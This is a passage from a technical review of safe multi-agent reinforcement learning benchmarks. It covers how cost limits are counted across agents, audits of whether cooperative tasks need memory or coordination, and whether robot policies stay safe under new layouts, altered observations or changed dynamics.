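MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks, with almost no cost on six of them, and its return on those seven was 28% to 60% of MAPPO's. MACPO stayed within the limit on only four tasks. One of these was Swimmer, where it was the only method to comply but failed at the task itself, with a negative return. The 2021 paper calls MACPO's constraints "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's "soft", but MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on fewer tasks here.

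Some loss of return is unavoidable, since the limit rules out the speeds at which MAPPO got its reward. But MAPPO-Lagrangian seems to have lost more than necessary. On the two-agent version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, its return was 1,751 at a cost of 0.33. Shmueli and Shperberg's own method, which trains mostly inside a learned simulator, had a return of 2,527 there at a cost of 16.6, still within the limit.

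Shmueli and Shperberg also show that a low cost early in training can be weak evidence that agents have learned to respect constraints. After a million steps with the two-agent Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.1 and a return of 439, compared with a return of 1,836 for their method. They attribute the low costs of MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO at this stage to policies that had not yet learned to move.

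There is some reason to think that a speed limit on a single body tests whether agents respect a constraint together. Each agent senses and moves only its own joints, so no agent sets the speed alone. Shmueli and Shperberg also took policies that had learned with messages between agents and ran them without messages. On HalfCheetah, average cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4, which is over the cost limit. But the three runs varied so much that one bad run could account for the whole increase, and neither version of Ant showed a comparable effect.

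The agents in these tasks control parts of one body and share one speed, one reward and one cost, so they never have to take turns. If they all push less hard, the body slows down. The cost doesn't show whether both halves of Ant pushed less hard or the back legs slowed the front ones. The tasks are useful for testing whether a training method can reduce cost when control is split between several networks, but they don't test whether one agent will give way to another.

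Giving the agents separate bodies doesn't guarantee such a test either. In Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* task, two robots drive to their own goals. They are instructed to avoid each other as well as the danger zones, but the documented costs cover only danger zones and, at the harder level, vases. LaMaSafe, the benchmark in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2024), also has separate robots. Its constraints, written in ordinary English, concern hazards such as lava, water and grass, which a robot can avoid without considering its teammates.

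### A corridor for one

A constraint that does need coordination is easy to construct. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor. The version below adds hidden destinations and invented numbers.

Robots A and B start each round at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for one. Each has a parcel, and there is an even chance that its destination is at the far end of the corridor. Otherwise the parcel is for someone nearby, and the robot stays out of the corridor. Neither robot knows the other's destination. A parcel that goes through the corridor earns the team 10 if the robot enters at once and 8 if it first waits for one turn, which is long enough for the other robot to get through. If both robots enter on the same turn, they scrape past each other and still deliver, but each incurs a cost of 1.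 (A cooperative task in which each agent acts on its own partial view is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This one also has costs.)

| Rule | Average return per round | Rounds with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter at once | 10 | 25% |
| Both wait a turn, then enter | 8 | 25% |
| A enters at once, B waits a turn | 9 | 0% |
| Neither ever enters | 0 | 0% |
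| B waits only when A needs the corridor | 9.5 | 0% |

If both robots wait, they collide just as often as before and deliver later. One has to go while the other waits, and they need to settle which goes first without seeing each other's destinations. A fixed right of way does this but lowers return by 1. The last rule lowers return by half as much, but B can follow it only if A has some way to reveal its destination.

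Under the fixed right of way, robot A has no collisions, but it enters the corridor whenever it has a parcel to take through, exactly as it would without a constraint on collisions. The team avoids collisions only because B holds back. This is an acceptable way to run a corridor, and roads work on the same principle. But the team's zero cost is no evidence that A's behaviour depends on the constraint, and anyone who buys A because of that record and pairs it with another robot like A will get a collision in a quarter of rounds.

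### Who pays for a collision

Suppose an episode has 100 of these rounds and the cost limit is the usual 25. If both robots always enter at once, they collide 25 times on average. Now consider a different team, in which A always charges through and B swerves out of its way, scraping the wall 40 times per episode. The two robots never touch. Whether each team passes depends on how the designer adds up the cost:

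| How the cost is counted | Both enter at once | A charges, B hits the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Each event once, for the team | 25, passes | 40, fails |
| Separately for each robot | A 25, B 25, both pass | A 0, passes; B 40, fails |
| Sum of the robots' costs | 50, fails | 40, fails |
| Mean of the robots' costs | 25, passes | 20, passes |

If each agent has a separate cost, A can comply by leaving the risk to B, and the cost of A's driving is then counted against B. Averaging the agents' costs hides the problem. In a team of ten, one robot could have a cost of 250 and the team would still pass, with a mean of 25, if the other nine had none. Shmueli and Shperberg define team cost as a mean, but every agent in their experiments has the same cost, so the mean doesn't hide any differences between agents.

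The software library MASA lets a designer combine these rules. In MASA's *Constrained Markov Game (CMG)* module, a budget can cover any group of agents, and the team passes only if each group's total cost is within its budget. MASA's *Multi-Agent CMG* tutorial applies this to the game Chicken. One crash costs each driver 1, which is within each driver's budget of 1, but the total of 2 exceeds their joint budget of 1.5, so the team fails.

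*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that safety in a cooperative team is a property of the whole team, since one collision between two agents can make everyone fail. That is a good reason to limit the team's total cost, but that limit doesn't determine which agents should change their behaviour. Two methods from October 2026 decide this on quite different grounds.

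*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost among agents according to their influence. In one of its tasks, three robots push a shared load past an obstacle. The method calculates how much a small change in each robot's push would have affected the team's worst violation, and assigns each robot a proportional share of the cost. Robots with influences of 6, 3 and 1, for instance, would bear 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. A robot that was pushing the load away from the obstacle could therefore bear the largest share of the cost.

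Cao and colleagues instead choose the shares that leave the team best off. The penalty for agent i is

μᵢ = n · λ · ρᵢ

where n is the number of agents, λ is the common price on cost and ρᵢ is the agent's share, with all the shares adding up to 1. If λ is 2 and two robots have equal shares, each pays 2 per unit of cost. If the shares are three quarters and one quarter, they pay 3 and 1. In the corridor, the larger share would go to the robot whose parcel can wait, even if both were equally responsible for the near miss. In a simulation of three buildings with a joint cap on electricity from the grid, the method gave larger shares to the two buildings that were overcooling their rooms. They cooled less, and their occupants became more comfortable.

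Both methods redistribute the penalty during training without changing the team's measured cost. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a well-behaved class of games, changing each agent's share of the penalty can alter the team's total reward while every binding cost stays at its limit. A results table that reports only the team's cost therefore can't show which agents are restraining themselves to meet the limit.

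### Violation and success in recent benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have constraints that apply to the whole team. Cao and colleagues cap the grid demand of three buildings, the rejected orders of 400 agents that manage stock in a supply network, and the rate of safety events among four cars. Zheng and colleagues require four robots to stay close enough to remain in radio contact at every step. In their traffic task, six districts send vehicles through a common centre, and a violation occurs when the centre holds more than about 8,786 vehicles. No single district can guarantee compliance, because an inflow that is safe on its own may be too much when added to traffic from the other five.

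Collisions also become harder to avoid as teams grow. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) points out that once a third robot is added, dodging one neighbour can mean steering into another.

Definitions of success are often strict. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), which includes trials with four real wheeled robots, a trial fails if any robot collides or misses its target. This rule suits tasks where every robot must arrive, but it makes scores hard to compare across team sizes. If each robot independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a team of four succeeds in 81 per cent of trials and a team of ten in 60 per cent.

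A strict definition of success also excludes robots that avoid collisions without attempting the task. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two four-legged robots carry a load through a gate. A heavy penalty can make the robots wander without approaching the gate, so the paper counts a run as successful only if they avoid collisions and arrive in time.

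It matters a great deal that both happen in the same episode. These are Zheng and colleagues' results for pushing the load past one obstacle:

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | No contact with the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian arrived without hitting the obstacle in 7 per cent of episodes. Someone who saw only the first two columns might put the figure at about a third. Even if arriving and staying clear were unrelated, the expected figure would be 11 per cent, but when MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided the obstacle, it usually failed to arrive. MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, did slightly better on the combined measure, though the difference is well within the variation between training runs. MACPO never arrived and still hit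 the obstacle in nine episodes out of ten.

Averages can also mislead when a crash removes an agent from the simulation, because an agent that crashes early uses little energy and time. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore divides average energy and time by the success rate. A team that uses 10 units of energy on average and succeeds half the time gets an energy score of 20.

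Shmueli and Shperberg define cost so that it also penalizes failing to do the task. They add a casualty cost to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles that normally has no safety cost. Every agent receives a cost for each allied unit lost. If the battle ends with enemies still alive, the surviving allies generally count as losses too, so a team can't avoid the cost by hiding. When cost was weighted very heavily, eight marines avoided combat, won no battles and received the maximum cost of 8. The drawback is that a cost of 8 could mean either that all eight marines died or that all eight hid and stayed healthy.

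On the same map, a learner that ignored cost had an average cost of 5.28 and won 63 per cent of its battles. One that learned a penalty for cost averaged 2.05 and won 95 per cent. Protecting the marines evidently helped them win, so low casualties in this battle may partly reflect good tactics rather than restraint.

Other suites still test safety and cooperation separately. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated hands play the piano, has one family of tasks with safety costs and another with several agents. The multi-agent tasks have a shared reward and no safety cost, so a high score on them is at most evidence of cooperation, and only if the task requires it.

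## Solving cooperative tasks without memory or coordination

A team can score well on a task that looks cooperative without cooperating much. To find out whether a benchmark allows this, researchers have removed something the team supposedly needs, such as its memory or its view of the game, and checked whether the score falls. They have mainly tested benchmarks with a shared reward and no safety cost, so their results are about cooperation rather than constraints. But a similar question applies to low safety cost, which an agent might achieve without the ability that people infer from it.

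### What a Dec-POMDP should demand

These benchmarks use the same formal model as the corridor example, a Dec-POMDP, but without costs. It has a group of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a shared reward, and a rule that gives each agent an observation at every step. The observation usually reveals only part of the state. Each agent chooses its action based on its own observations and actions so far, and the state and the agents' joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that together earn the highest expected return.

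Suppose the delivery robots' corridor has a bend. Robot B sees robot A go in and then loses sight of it. Two turns later, the entrance looks the same as if A had never been there. A policy with memory can tell these two cases apart, while a reactive policy has to treat them alike, so B will either sometimes drive into A or sometimes wait when the corridor is empty.

A lone robot would have the same trouble with a cart that rolled out of view. Unlike the cart, A makes choices based on things B can't see, such as the destination of A's parcel. To choose well, B has to estimate what A knows and how A will act on it, while A does the same for B.

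Finding the best policies exactly is infeasible for large problems. Dec-POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve all of them in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Researchers instead use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and often give the training algorithm information that the agents lack. When such a team earns a high return, people tend to conclude that its members have learned to keep track of what is hidden and to anticipate each other.

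### StarCraft battles from a script

An influential check of this assumption concerned the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which has 14 battle maps and gives each agent control of one army unit. By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of the maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose only inputs were each agent's identity number and the number of steps since the battle began. Such a policy, called open-loop, can't react to anything that happens, although it may choose randomly between actions.

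On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, scripts trained with MAPPO won about as often as teams that could see the battle. Teams with normal observations did better overall, sometimes by a lot. But on all but four maps, either MAPPO or another algorithm, QMIX, could learn a good script.

The scripts worked because every battle on a given map started with the same units in the same places. If the start never varies and each action always has the same effect, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy, however little the agents can see. SMAC hides distant enemies from each agent, but the armies start close together and units can see further than they can shoot, so an agent can usually see whatever matters for its next move.

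Ellis and colleagues therefore distinguish "meaningful partial observability" from the ordinary kind. It requires that one agent observe something relevant to another agent's choice, which the other agent neither knows nor can infer from its own observation. The bend in the corridor would not meet this requirement if B could work out everything it needed from its own side.

Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws the units and starting positions at random before each battle, and scripts failed on every map. They also made a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. With six allies against five enemies, teams in this version struggled to win even a modest share of battles, while teams whose members could all see the enemies they came across nearly solved some maps.

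### Predicting teammates by habit

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) removed the clock as well. They built a game in which agents cooperate by predicting their teammates' actions. At each step, every agent picks an action and guesses what the others are picking, and the team's reward rises with the number of correct guesses. Normally each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step, but "blind" agents see nothing, not even their own past actions.

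Blind agents scored 8.9 with a recurrent network, compared with 10.0 for agents that could see, and 9.2 with a reactive network, compared with 9.6. The agents had settled into fixed patterns of action during training, so their teammates could guess correctly without looking.

These habits worked poorly with unfamiliar partners. When the experimenters replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions, every kind of team's score fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. They then trained new agents with such partners, whose cycles began at a random point in each episode. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle and predict the next action, reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks were therefore capable of learning this kind of prediction, but the original game didn't require it.

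Habits like the fixed right of way in the corridor may be all a team needs if it will always work together in the same conditions. But the team's score is not evidence that its members could adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

A prediction game built to make this point doesn't show how common the problem is. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for it in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. These include:

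- three tasks from the Multi-Particle Environments (MPE), where simple agents move around landmarks and may send messages;
- 12 battles from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, nine of them on original maps and three in the style of SMACv2;
- 16 kitchens from two versions of Overcooked, in which cooks prepare food together;
- the two-player version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own;
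- five MaBrax tasks, in which several agents control parts of one walking robot.

They trained four kinds of team, which came from two algorithms with and without memory. The algorithms were MAPPO and IPPO, or independent PPO. They differ in the critic, a network that estimates future return during training. MAPPO's critic sees information from the whole team, while in IPPO each agent has a critic of its own. There were ten training runs of each kind, with settings tuned for each scenario. (The first version of Overcooked shows every cook the whole kitchen, which makes a shared critic redundant, so they used only IPPO there.)

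The memory comparison pairs each recurrent run with a reactive run that has the same scenario, algorithm and random seed, and subtracts the reactive team's return from the recurrent team's. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. Memory counts as useful if the result is significant at the 5 per cent level and the recurrent agents' actions depend on their history.

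The second condition requires a way to measure dependence. Tessera and colleagues use conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Suppose that B, given what it sees at the corridor entrance, goes in half the time. That is one bit of uncertainty. If knowing whether A went in two turns ago settles what B will do, the uncertainty falls to zero and the measure is one bit. If B ignores the past, the measure is zero. Dividing by H(Y | Z) turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. The same formula, with different quantities in it, gives four measures:

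| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of history | An agent's past | Its action | Its current observation |
| Teammate information | An agent's past and current observation | A teammate's action | The teammate's own past and current observation |
| Synchronous coupling | An agent's action | A teammate's action at the same step | Both agents' current observations |
| Influence over time | An agent's past | A teammate's action | The teammate's own past |

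Estimates from a limited number of episodes can be above zero even when no dependence exists. To correct for this, the experimenters shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the estimates. Shuffling preserves how often an agent took each action but breaks any connection with its past or its teammates. They counted a measure as present if its value in the real data exceeded its average in the shuffled data. For each scenario, they took the highest value across agents and kinds of team.

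These are the numbers of scenarios that met each criterion:

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raises return | Teammate information predicts actions | Synchronous coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
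| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised return in only 16 (43 per cent). MPE, which has only three scenarios, was the only suite in which every scenario met every criterion.

Those three tasks show how coordination can depend on the information agents lack. Influence over time was strongest in Speaker–Listener, where one agent sees the goal but can't move, and the other can move but learns the goal only through a narrow message channel. The measures for history and teammate information were highest in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. Agents used their history least in Simple Reference, where they have less to remember because each knows the other's goal and has a wider channel for passing it on at every step.

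### Does a missing memory gain mean that memory isn't needed?

Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning that Dec-POMDPs are supposed to demand. For memory, this is only partly right. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy earns at least as much as the best reactive one, provided that the networks are otherwise equally capable. If the recurrent team earns less, training has failed to find the best recurrent policy. The median difference favored the reactive teams in nine of the 11 Overcooked V2 kitchens, and on the MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, the recurrent teams earned about 1,000 less. These comparisons therefore can't show how much memory would help a well-trained team.

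Hanabi is the clearest case for caution. Researchers regard the game as a classic test of reasoning about hidden information, yet memory made no significant difference to scores. The 2025 paper took a similar result to mean that players could manage without memory, whereas the 2026 paper attributes the lack of difference to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of recurrent networks. Tessera and colleagues mentioned another possible explanation in a footnote to the 2025 paper: their agents could see the entire discard pile, not only its top card. Players who can always look up which cards have gone have less need to remember them.

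Agents can see everything in the five kitchens in the first version of Overcooked, so there was little reason to expect memory to help there, and it shouldn't count as a flaw if it doesn't. Memory helps in 16 of the other 32 scenarios.

Some of the gain from memory may come from keeping time rather than from working out what is hidden. A recurrent network can count steps, which a reactive one can't do unless the time is among its inputs. Memory helped on all nine original StarCraft maps, but the largest median gains were on 2s3z and 3s5z, two of the maps where a script that acted only on the time had done about as well as a team that could see the battle. This explanation is a conjecture, and SMAX is a reimplementation whose battles may play out differently from those in SMAC.

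In 21 of the 37 scenarios, tests with these algorithms gave no reliable evidence that adding memory raised the score. High returns there are not evidence that a team uses memory well, regardless of how a better algorithm might perform in future. Tessera and colleagues note in their limitations section that their measures describe the behaviour that particular algorithms learned, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results.

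### Coordination and statistical dependence

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, coordination often relies on "brittle, synchronous action coupling rather than robust temporal influence". The counts don't support this well. Influence over time appeared in 30 scenarios and synchronous coupling in 24. Ten scenarios had influence over time without synchronous coupling, so 20 had both and only four had synchronous coupling alone.

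The counts also don't show how weak the coupling was. All five kitchens in the first Overcooked met the criterion, but knowing one cook's action removed only about 1 to 2 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the other's. Coupling that weak may be real and still have little to do with how the cooks do their work.

It is also easy for a weak effect to count. If there were no dependence at all, an estimate would exceed the average of its shuffled copies about half the time. With four kinds of team, at least one estimate would do so in roughly 94 per cent of scenarios (1 − 0.5⁴). The actual rate of false alarms must be lower, since synchronous coupling was absent from 13 scenarios, but nobody has measured it. Tessera and colleagues call their procedure conservative, but it is cautious only about concluding that agents don't coordinate.

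There is some evidence that the measures detect real differences. Overcooked V2 hides information from the cooks by design, and the share of kitchens in which teammate information predicted actions rose from one in five in the original Overcooked to nine in 11. The StarCraft redesign had a similar aim, but the share was two thirds on both the old and new maps.

These measures can fail to detect coordination that follows a fixed rule. Under the fixed right of way, robot B always waits a turn if its parcel has to go through the corridor. B's observation fully determines its action, so knowing A's action gives no further information about B's. Synchronous coupling is therefore zero, even though the robots coordinate well enough to avoid every collision.

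Statistical dependence also doesn't establish causation. The paper calls influence over time "genuine causal influence" in one of its decision rules, but says in its discussion of robustness that the measures capture only statistical dependence. Suppose robots A and B each set off when they see a traffic light turn green, and A sees it one step before B. A's past then helps predict B's action, but B would have set off anyway. To establish influence, an experimenter would have to change what A does and see whether B responds.

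Tessera and colleagues carried out one intervention, adding noise to agents' observations. Return fell further in Simple Spread, where actions depended more on current observations, than in Simple Reference. This is expected if the measure of that dependence is informative. But they compared only two tasks with one kind of team, and they warn that a high value of this measure doesn't guarantee sensitivity to noise.

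### How far the analogy with safety goes

None of the 37 scenarios has a safety cost or a cost limit. The audit therefore provides no direct evidence of whether agents in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX respect constraints, and there is no equivalent of the 43 per cent figure for those benchmarks. It does give a reason to check them. In cooperative benchmarks, people inferred an ability from a high return before anyone had tested whether a simpler policy could achieve the same return. Inferring constraint dependence from a low cost has the same weakness.

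Respecting constraints is a different ability from remembering or coordinating. A reactive robot that steers round every danger zone its lidar detects is constraint dependent even though it remembers nothing, so a safety benchmark is not defective just because reactive policies can pass it. Safety Gym's random layouts also stop agents from relying on memorised routes, much as SMACv2's random battles stop them from relying on fixed sequences of actions.

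The analogy is closest for Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent speed limits. All five MaBrax tasks use a body that also appears in that suite, divided among the same number of agents. Memory helped on only one of the five, and in the 2025 paper even blind agents earned what Tessera and colleagues call non-trivial returns on some of them. Agents evidently don't always need to observe much to move such a body forward. They might not need to observe much to keep it below a speed limit either, since a steady gait could be slow enough. But the simulators differ and MaBrax has no speed limit, so this would need testing.

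For tasks with safety constraints, the natural equivalent of a blind agent is a robot without hazard sensors. No one appears to have published an audit comparing the scores of robots trained without these sensors with those of normal robots on the standard safe reinforcement learning suites. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* lists partial observability and decentralised safety among five open problems, but it presents them as challenges for algorithms rather than as possible gaps in what benchmarks test.

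The closest experiment is in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026). A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal without passing through either of two pillars. The policy is reactive and receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the goal's location, but no information about the pillars. A straight path to any goal would hit at least one pillar, so the policy has to learn a detour. With a simple collision penalty, the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar in 95 per cent of episodes.

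The arm could do this without sensing the pillars because they always stood in nearly the same place, shifting by at most 15 millimetres. It had learned a safe path rather than how to avoid pillars. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 millimetres to 55, the arm followed the same path, and the share of safe, successful episodes fell to about 10 per cent. Anyone who saw only the 95 per cent result might have thought the arm was responding to obstacles it could not detect. This was a custom task with a penalty in the reward and no cost limit. Following a learned path also depends on a fixed layout, so it would not work on Safety Gym's random layouts.

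Some experiments on teams with safety requirements remove communication instead of sensors, with mixed results. When Shmueli and Shperberg cut off their agents' messages, return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,527 to 982, but return on Ant with four agents didn't fall. As they point out, this shows how agents perform after losing messages they trained with. Testing whether the task requires messages would mean training a team that never had them.

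The theory in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) requires neighbouring agents to each calculate a number and agree on the highest. On a three-agent task from MPE, safety and performance changed little when each agent used its own number instead. The agents could still observe their surroundings, so this experiment shows only that they did not need to share these numbers.

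*Co2PO* (2026), by contrast, provides some evidence that agents used hazard information, at least with its method, which trains them to send messages about hazards. Removing the training signal for hazards made the messages less relevant to danger and worsened compliance.

A more direct test could conveniently use the casualty cost that Shmueli and Shperberg added to SMAC. The armies start every battle on a given map in the same positions, and scripts have already won many of these battles. Nobody seems to have checked whether a script could also keep casualties low.

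## Whether safe behaviour survives a change of conditions

The robot arm that couldn't sense the pillars became unsafe once the pillars were wider. A policy that does sense hazards can fail in a similar way, because training corrects its behaviour only in the situations that come up during training.

Suppose that on every training floor the danger zones lie at least a metre from the walls. A robot can then avoid them either by steering round them or by hugging the walls. If both rules earn about the same return, nothing in training favours either, and the difference will show only on a floor with a zone beside a wall. Even a robot that has learned to steer round the zones may go wrong on unfamiliar input. A neural network produces an action for any observation, and if nothing similar came up in training, no penalty has corrected that action. A robot that has learned to keep its distance also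 seldom skids towards a danger zone, so it may get little practice at recovering.

An agent trained on a small set of floors may also learn clues that don't hold on other floors. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that reusing environments introduces unwanted changes in the dynamics the agent learns from. With only ten floors, for example, the agent might be able to identify the floor, and therefore the position of everything else, from the position of one pillar. On an eleventh floor with a pillar in the same place, it would expect the wrong layout.

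### New layouts

Safety Gym's random layouts largely avoid this last problem. The suite has no separate test layouts, but they are hardly necessary for this purpose, because Ray and colleagues allow essentially unlimited variations and a robot almost never encounters the same layout twice. An average cost of 22 is therefore decent evidence of how the agent would behave on new layouts of the same kind.

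The number of danger zones, the robot's mass, the grip of its wheels and the accuracy of its lidar are the same in testing as in training, so the test results are not evidence of how safely the agent would behave on a different kind of floor. Holding back some layouts from the same range for testing wouldn't change any of these four conditions.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents trained on a limited number of layouts. Their simplest world is a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, stepping on lava earns −1, and either ends the episode. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm that ignores separate cost signals, on up to 1,000 layouts and then gave it a single attempt at each new one. It still walked into lava on some of them, although lava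 looked and worked exactly as it had in training. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava, even though it could have wandered harmlessly until time ran out. Training on more layouts does help, and Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly on similar grids after training on 10,000 of them.

Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced the number of deaths. Adding a second network to block moves it classified as fatal also reduced deaths, but with more than 100 training layouts it left more grids unsolved. Kenton and colleagues then tested PPO agents trained on between 10 and 200 levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava. Averaging five agents made no significant difference there. They suspect this is because a bad jump commits the agent to a death several steps later, whereas in the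 grid the fatal move comes immediately before the death.

These experiments use a penalty in the reward and have no cost limit, so they show how hard it is to generalise about a hazard from few examples, not how constrained methods perform. The "safety transfer" experiments in CRAX, which introduced the constraint halfway through training, do use constrained methods. In a related experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents at each of the three difficulty levels in turn, from lowest to highest. This improved results on the two-legged walk and under the low ceiling, but not on the Goal task. In both experiments the agents kept learning in the environment where they were scored, so neither tests whether safe behaviour survives a change of conditions. A direct test would run a policy trained at the first level on the third with no further training.

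### Nothing to spare at the limit

A robot that uses its whole cost limit is especially easy to push over it. Suppose a policy π has an average cost of C(π, e) in its training environment e and C(π, e′) in a new environment e′. It complies in the new one only if

C(π, e′) − C(π, e) ≤ d − C(π, e)

The left side is the extra cost from the change, and the right side is the margin. If a robot's average cost is 25 and the limit is 25, the margin is zero, so any increase breaks the limit. Suppose extra danger zones raise every robot's average cost by half. A robot at 25 rises to 37.5 and breaks the limit, but one at 15 rises to 22.5 and stays within it.

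Lagrangian training tends to remove the margin between an agent's cost and the limit, because the multiplier λ falls whenever cost drops below the limit. On a task where incurring more cost earns more reward, the best policy uses its whole allowance, so this isn't a defect in the method. PPO-Lagrangian's policy for the easiest level of CRAX's Goal task, with an average cost of 24.9, is a good solution to the formal problem, but a cost increase of half a per cent would put it over the limit. SACLag, a Lagrangian version of the SAC algorithm, had a cost of only 5.4 on the same task. Its cost could more than quadruple without exceeding the limit, though it earned less reward.

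A designer can leave a safety margin by training the agent to a stricter limit than the real one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each across all the environments. But lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. To choose the margin, the designer also has to guess how far conditions will change.

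### Altered observations

A policy with a low average cost can still be close to violating its constraints. Liu and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method on two tasks with three robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged robot) and a cost limit of 5. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast along a lane and incurs cost for speeding or leaving the lane. In the Circle task, it earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a permitted strip. They then altered the trained robots' observations without changing their true positions or speeds. Each number in the observation could shift by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two robots.

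Some shifts were random, and others came from an algorithm that searched at each step for the shift most likely to raise future cost. The fourth column of results below is for robots that Liu and colleagues trained while this algorithm altered their observations. The last column shows how much return those robots lost in ordinary conditions.

| Task | Cost, no shifts | Cost, random shifts | Cost, worst-case shifts | Worst-case cost after special training | Return lost |
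|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 24% |
| Four-legged, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 12% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Four-legged, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 1.9 | 35% |

All six ordinary policies stayed within the limit when their observations were accurate. Random shifts in the observations put four of them over the limit, and worst-case shifts put all six over.

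In the Run task, the car's cost rose from almost zero to 184 in an episode of 200 steps, probably because it had been driving just below the speed limit. The cost was 1 for each step above the limit and 0 for each step below it, so a car at 99 per cent of the permitted speed had the same cost as a parked one. The car's return rose by 11 per cent under the worst-case shifts. Return in this task mostly measures progress along the lane, so a modest increase in speed seems to have been enough to take the car over the limit.

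Liu and colleagues also tried shifts that maximise the robot's reward and ignore its cost. These often raised cost more than the shifts designed to raise it. On the Run task, they raised the four-legged robot's cost to 120.7. This makes sense if a task has tempting policies, because pushing the robot towards higher reward then also pushes it towards unsafe behaviour. Anyone who monitors only the robot's reward will miss the failure.

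Training robots against one type of shift only partly protected them against the other. The robots in the fourth column of results stayed within the limit under the shifts they had trained with, but five of the six exceeded it when the shifts maximised reward.

The worst-case figures assume an adversary who controls the sensors. Ordinary sensor faults aren't chosen to do the most damage, so the random column is a better guide to their effects. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on cost that depends on how much an altered observation changes the policy's action probabilities, but it gives little reassurance in either case. If each step costs at most 1, total discounted cost can never exceed 200 with their discount factor of 0.995. Even when the change in action probabilities is at most 0.1 per cent, the bound allows a cost about 143 above the limit.

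### New dynamics

A change in the physics can make a familiar action unsafe even if the robot's sensors are perfect. The car that needed 40 metres to stop would need 80 if its brakes worked half as well, so a policy that had learned to brake 50 metres from an obstacle would hit it. This matters because the usual plan is to train in a simulator and then move to a real robot. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) call this problem safe transfer, in which an agent learns in a low-stakes environment and has to keep satisfying its constraints in a more complex, high-stakes one.

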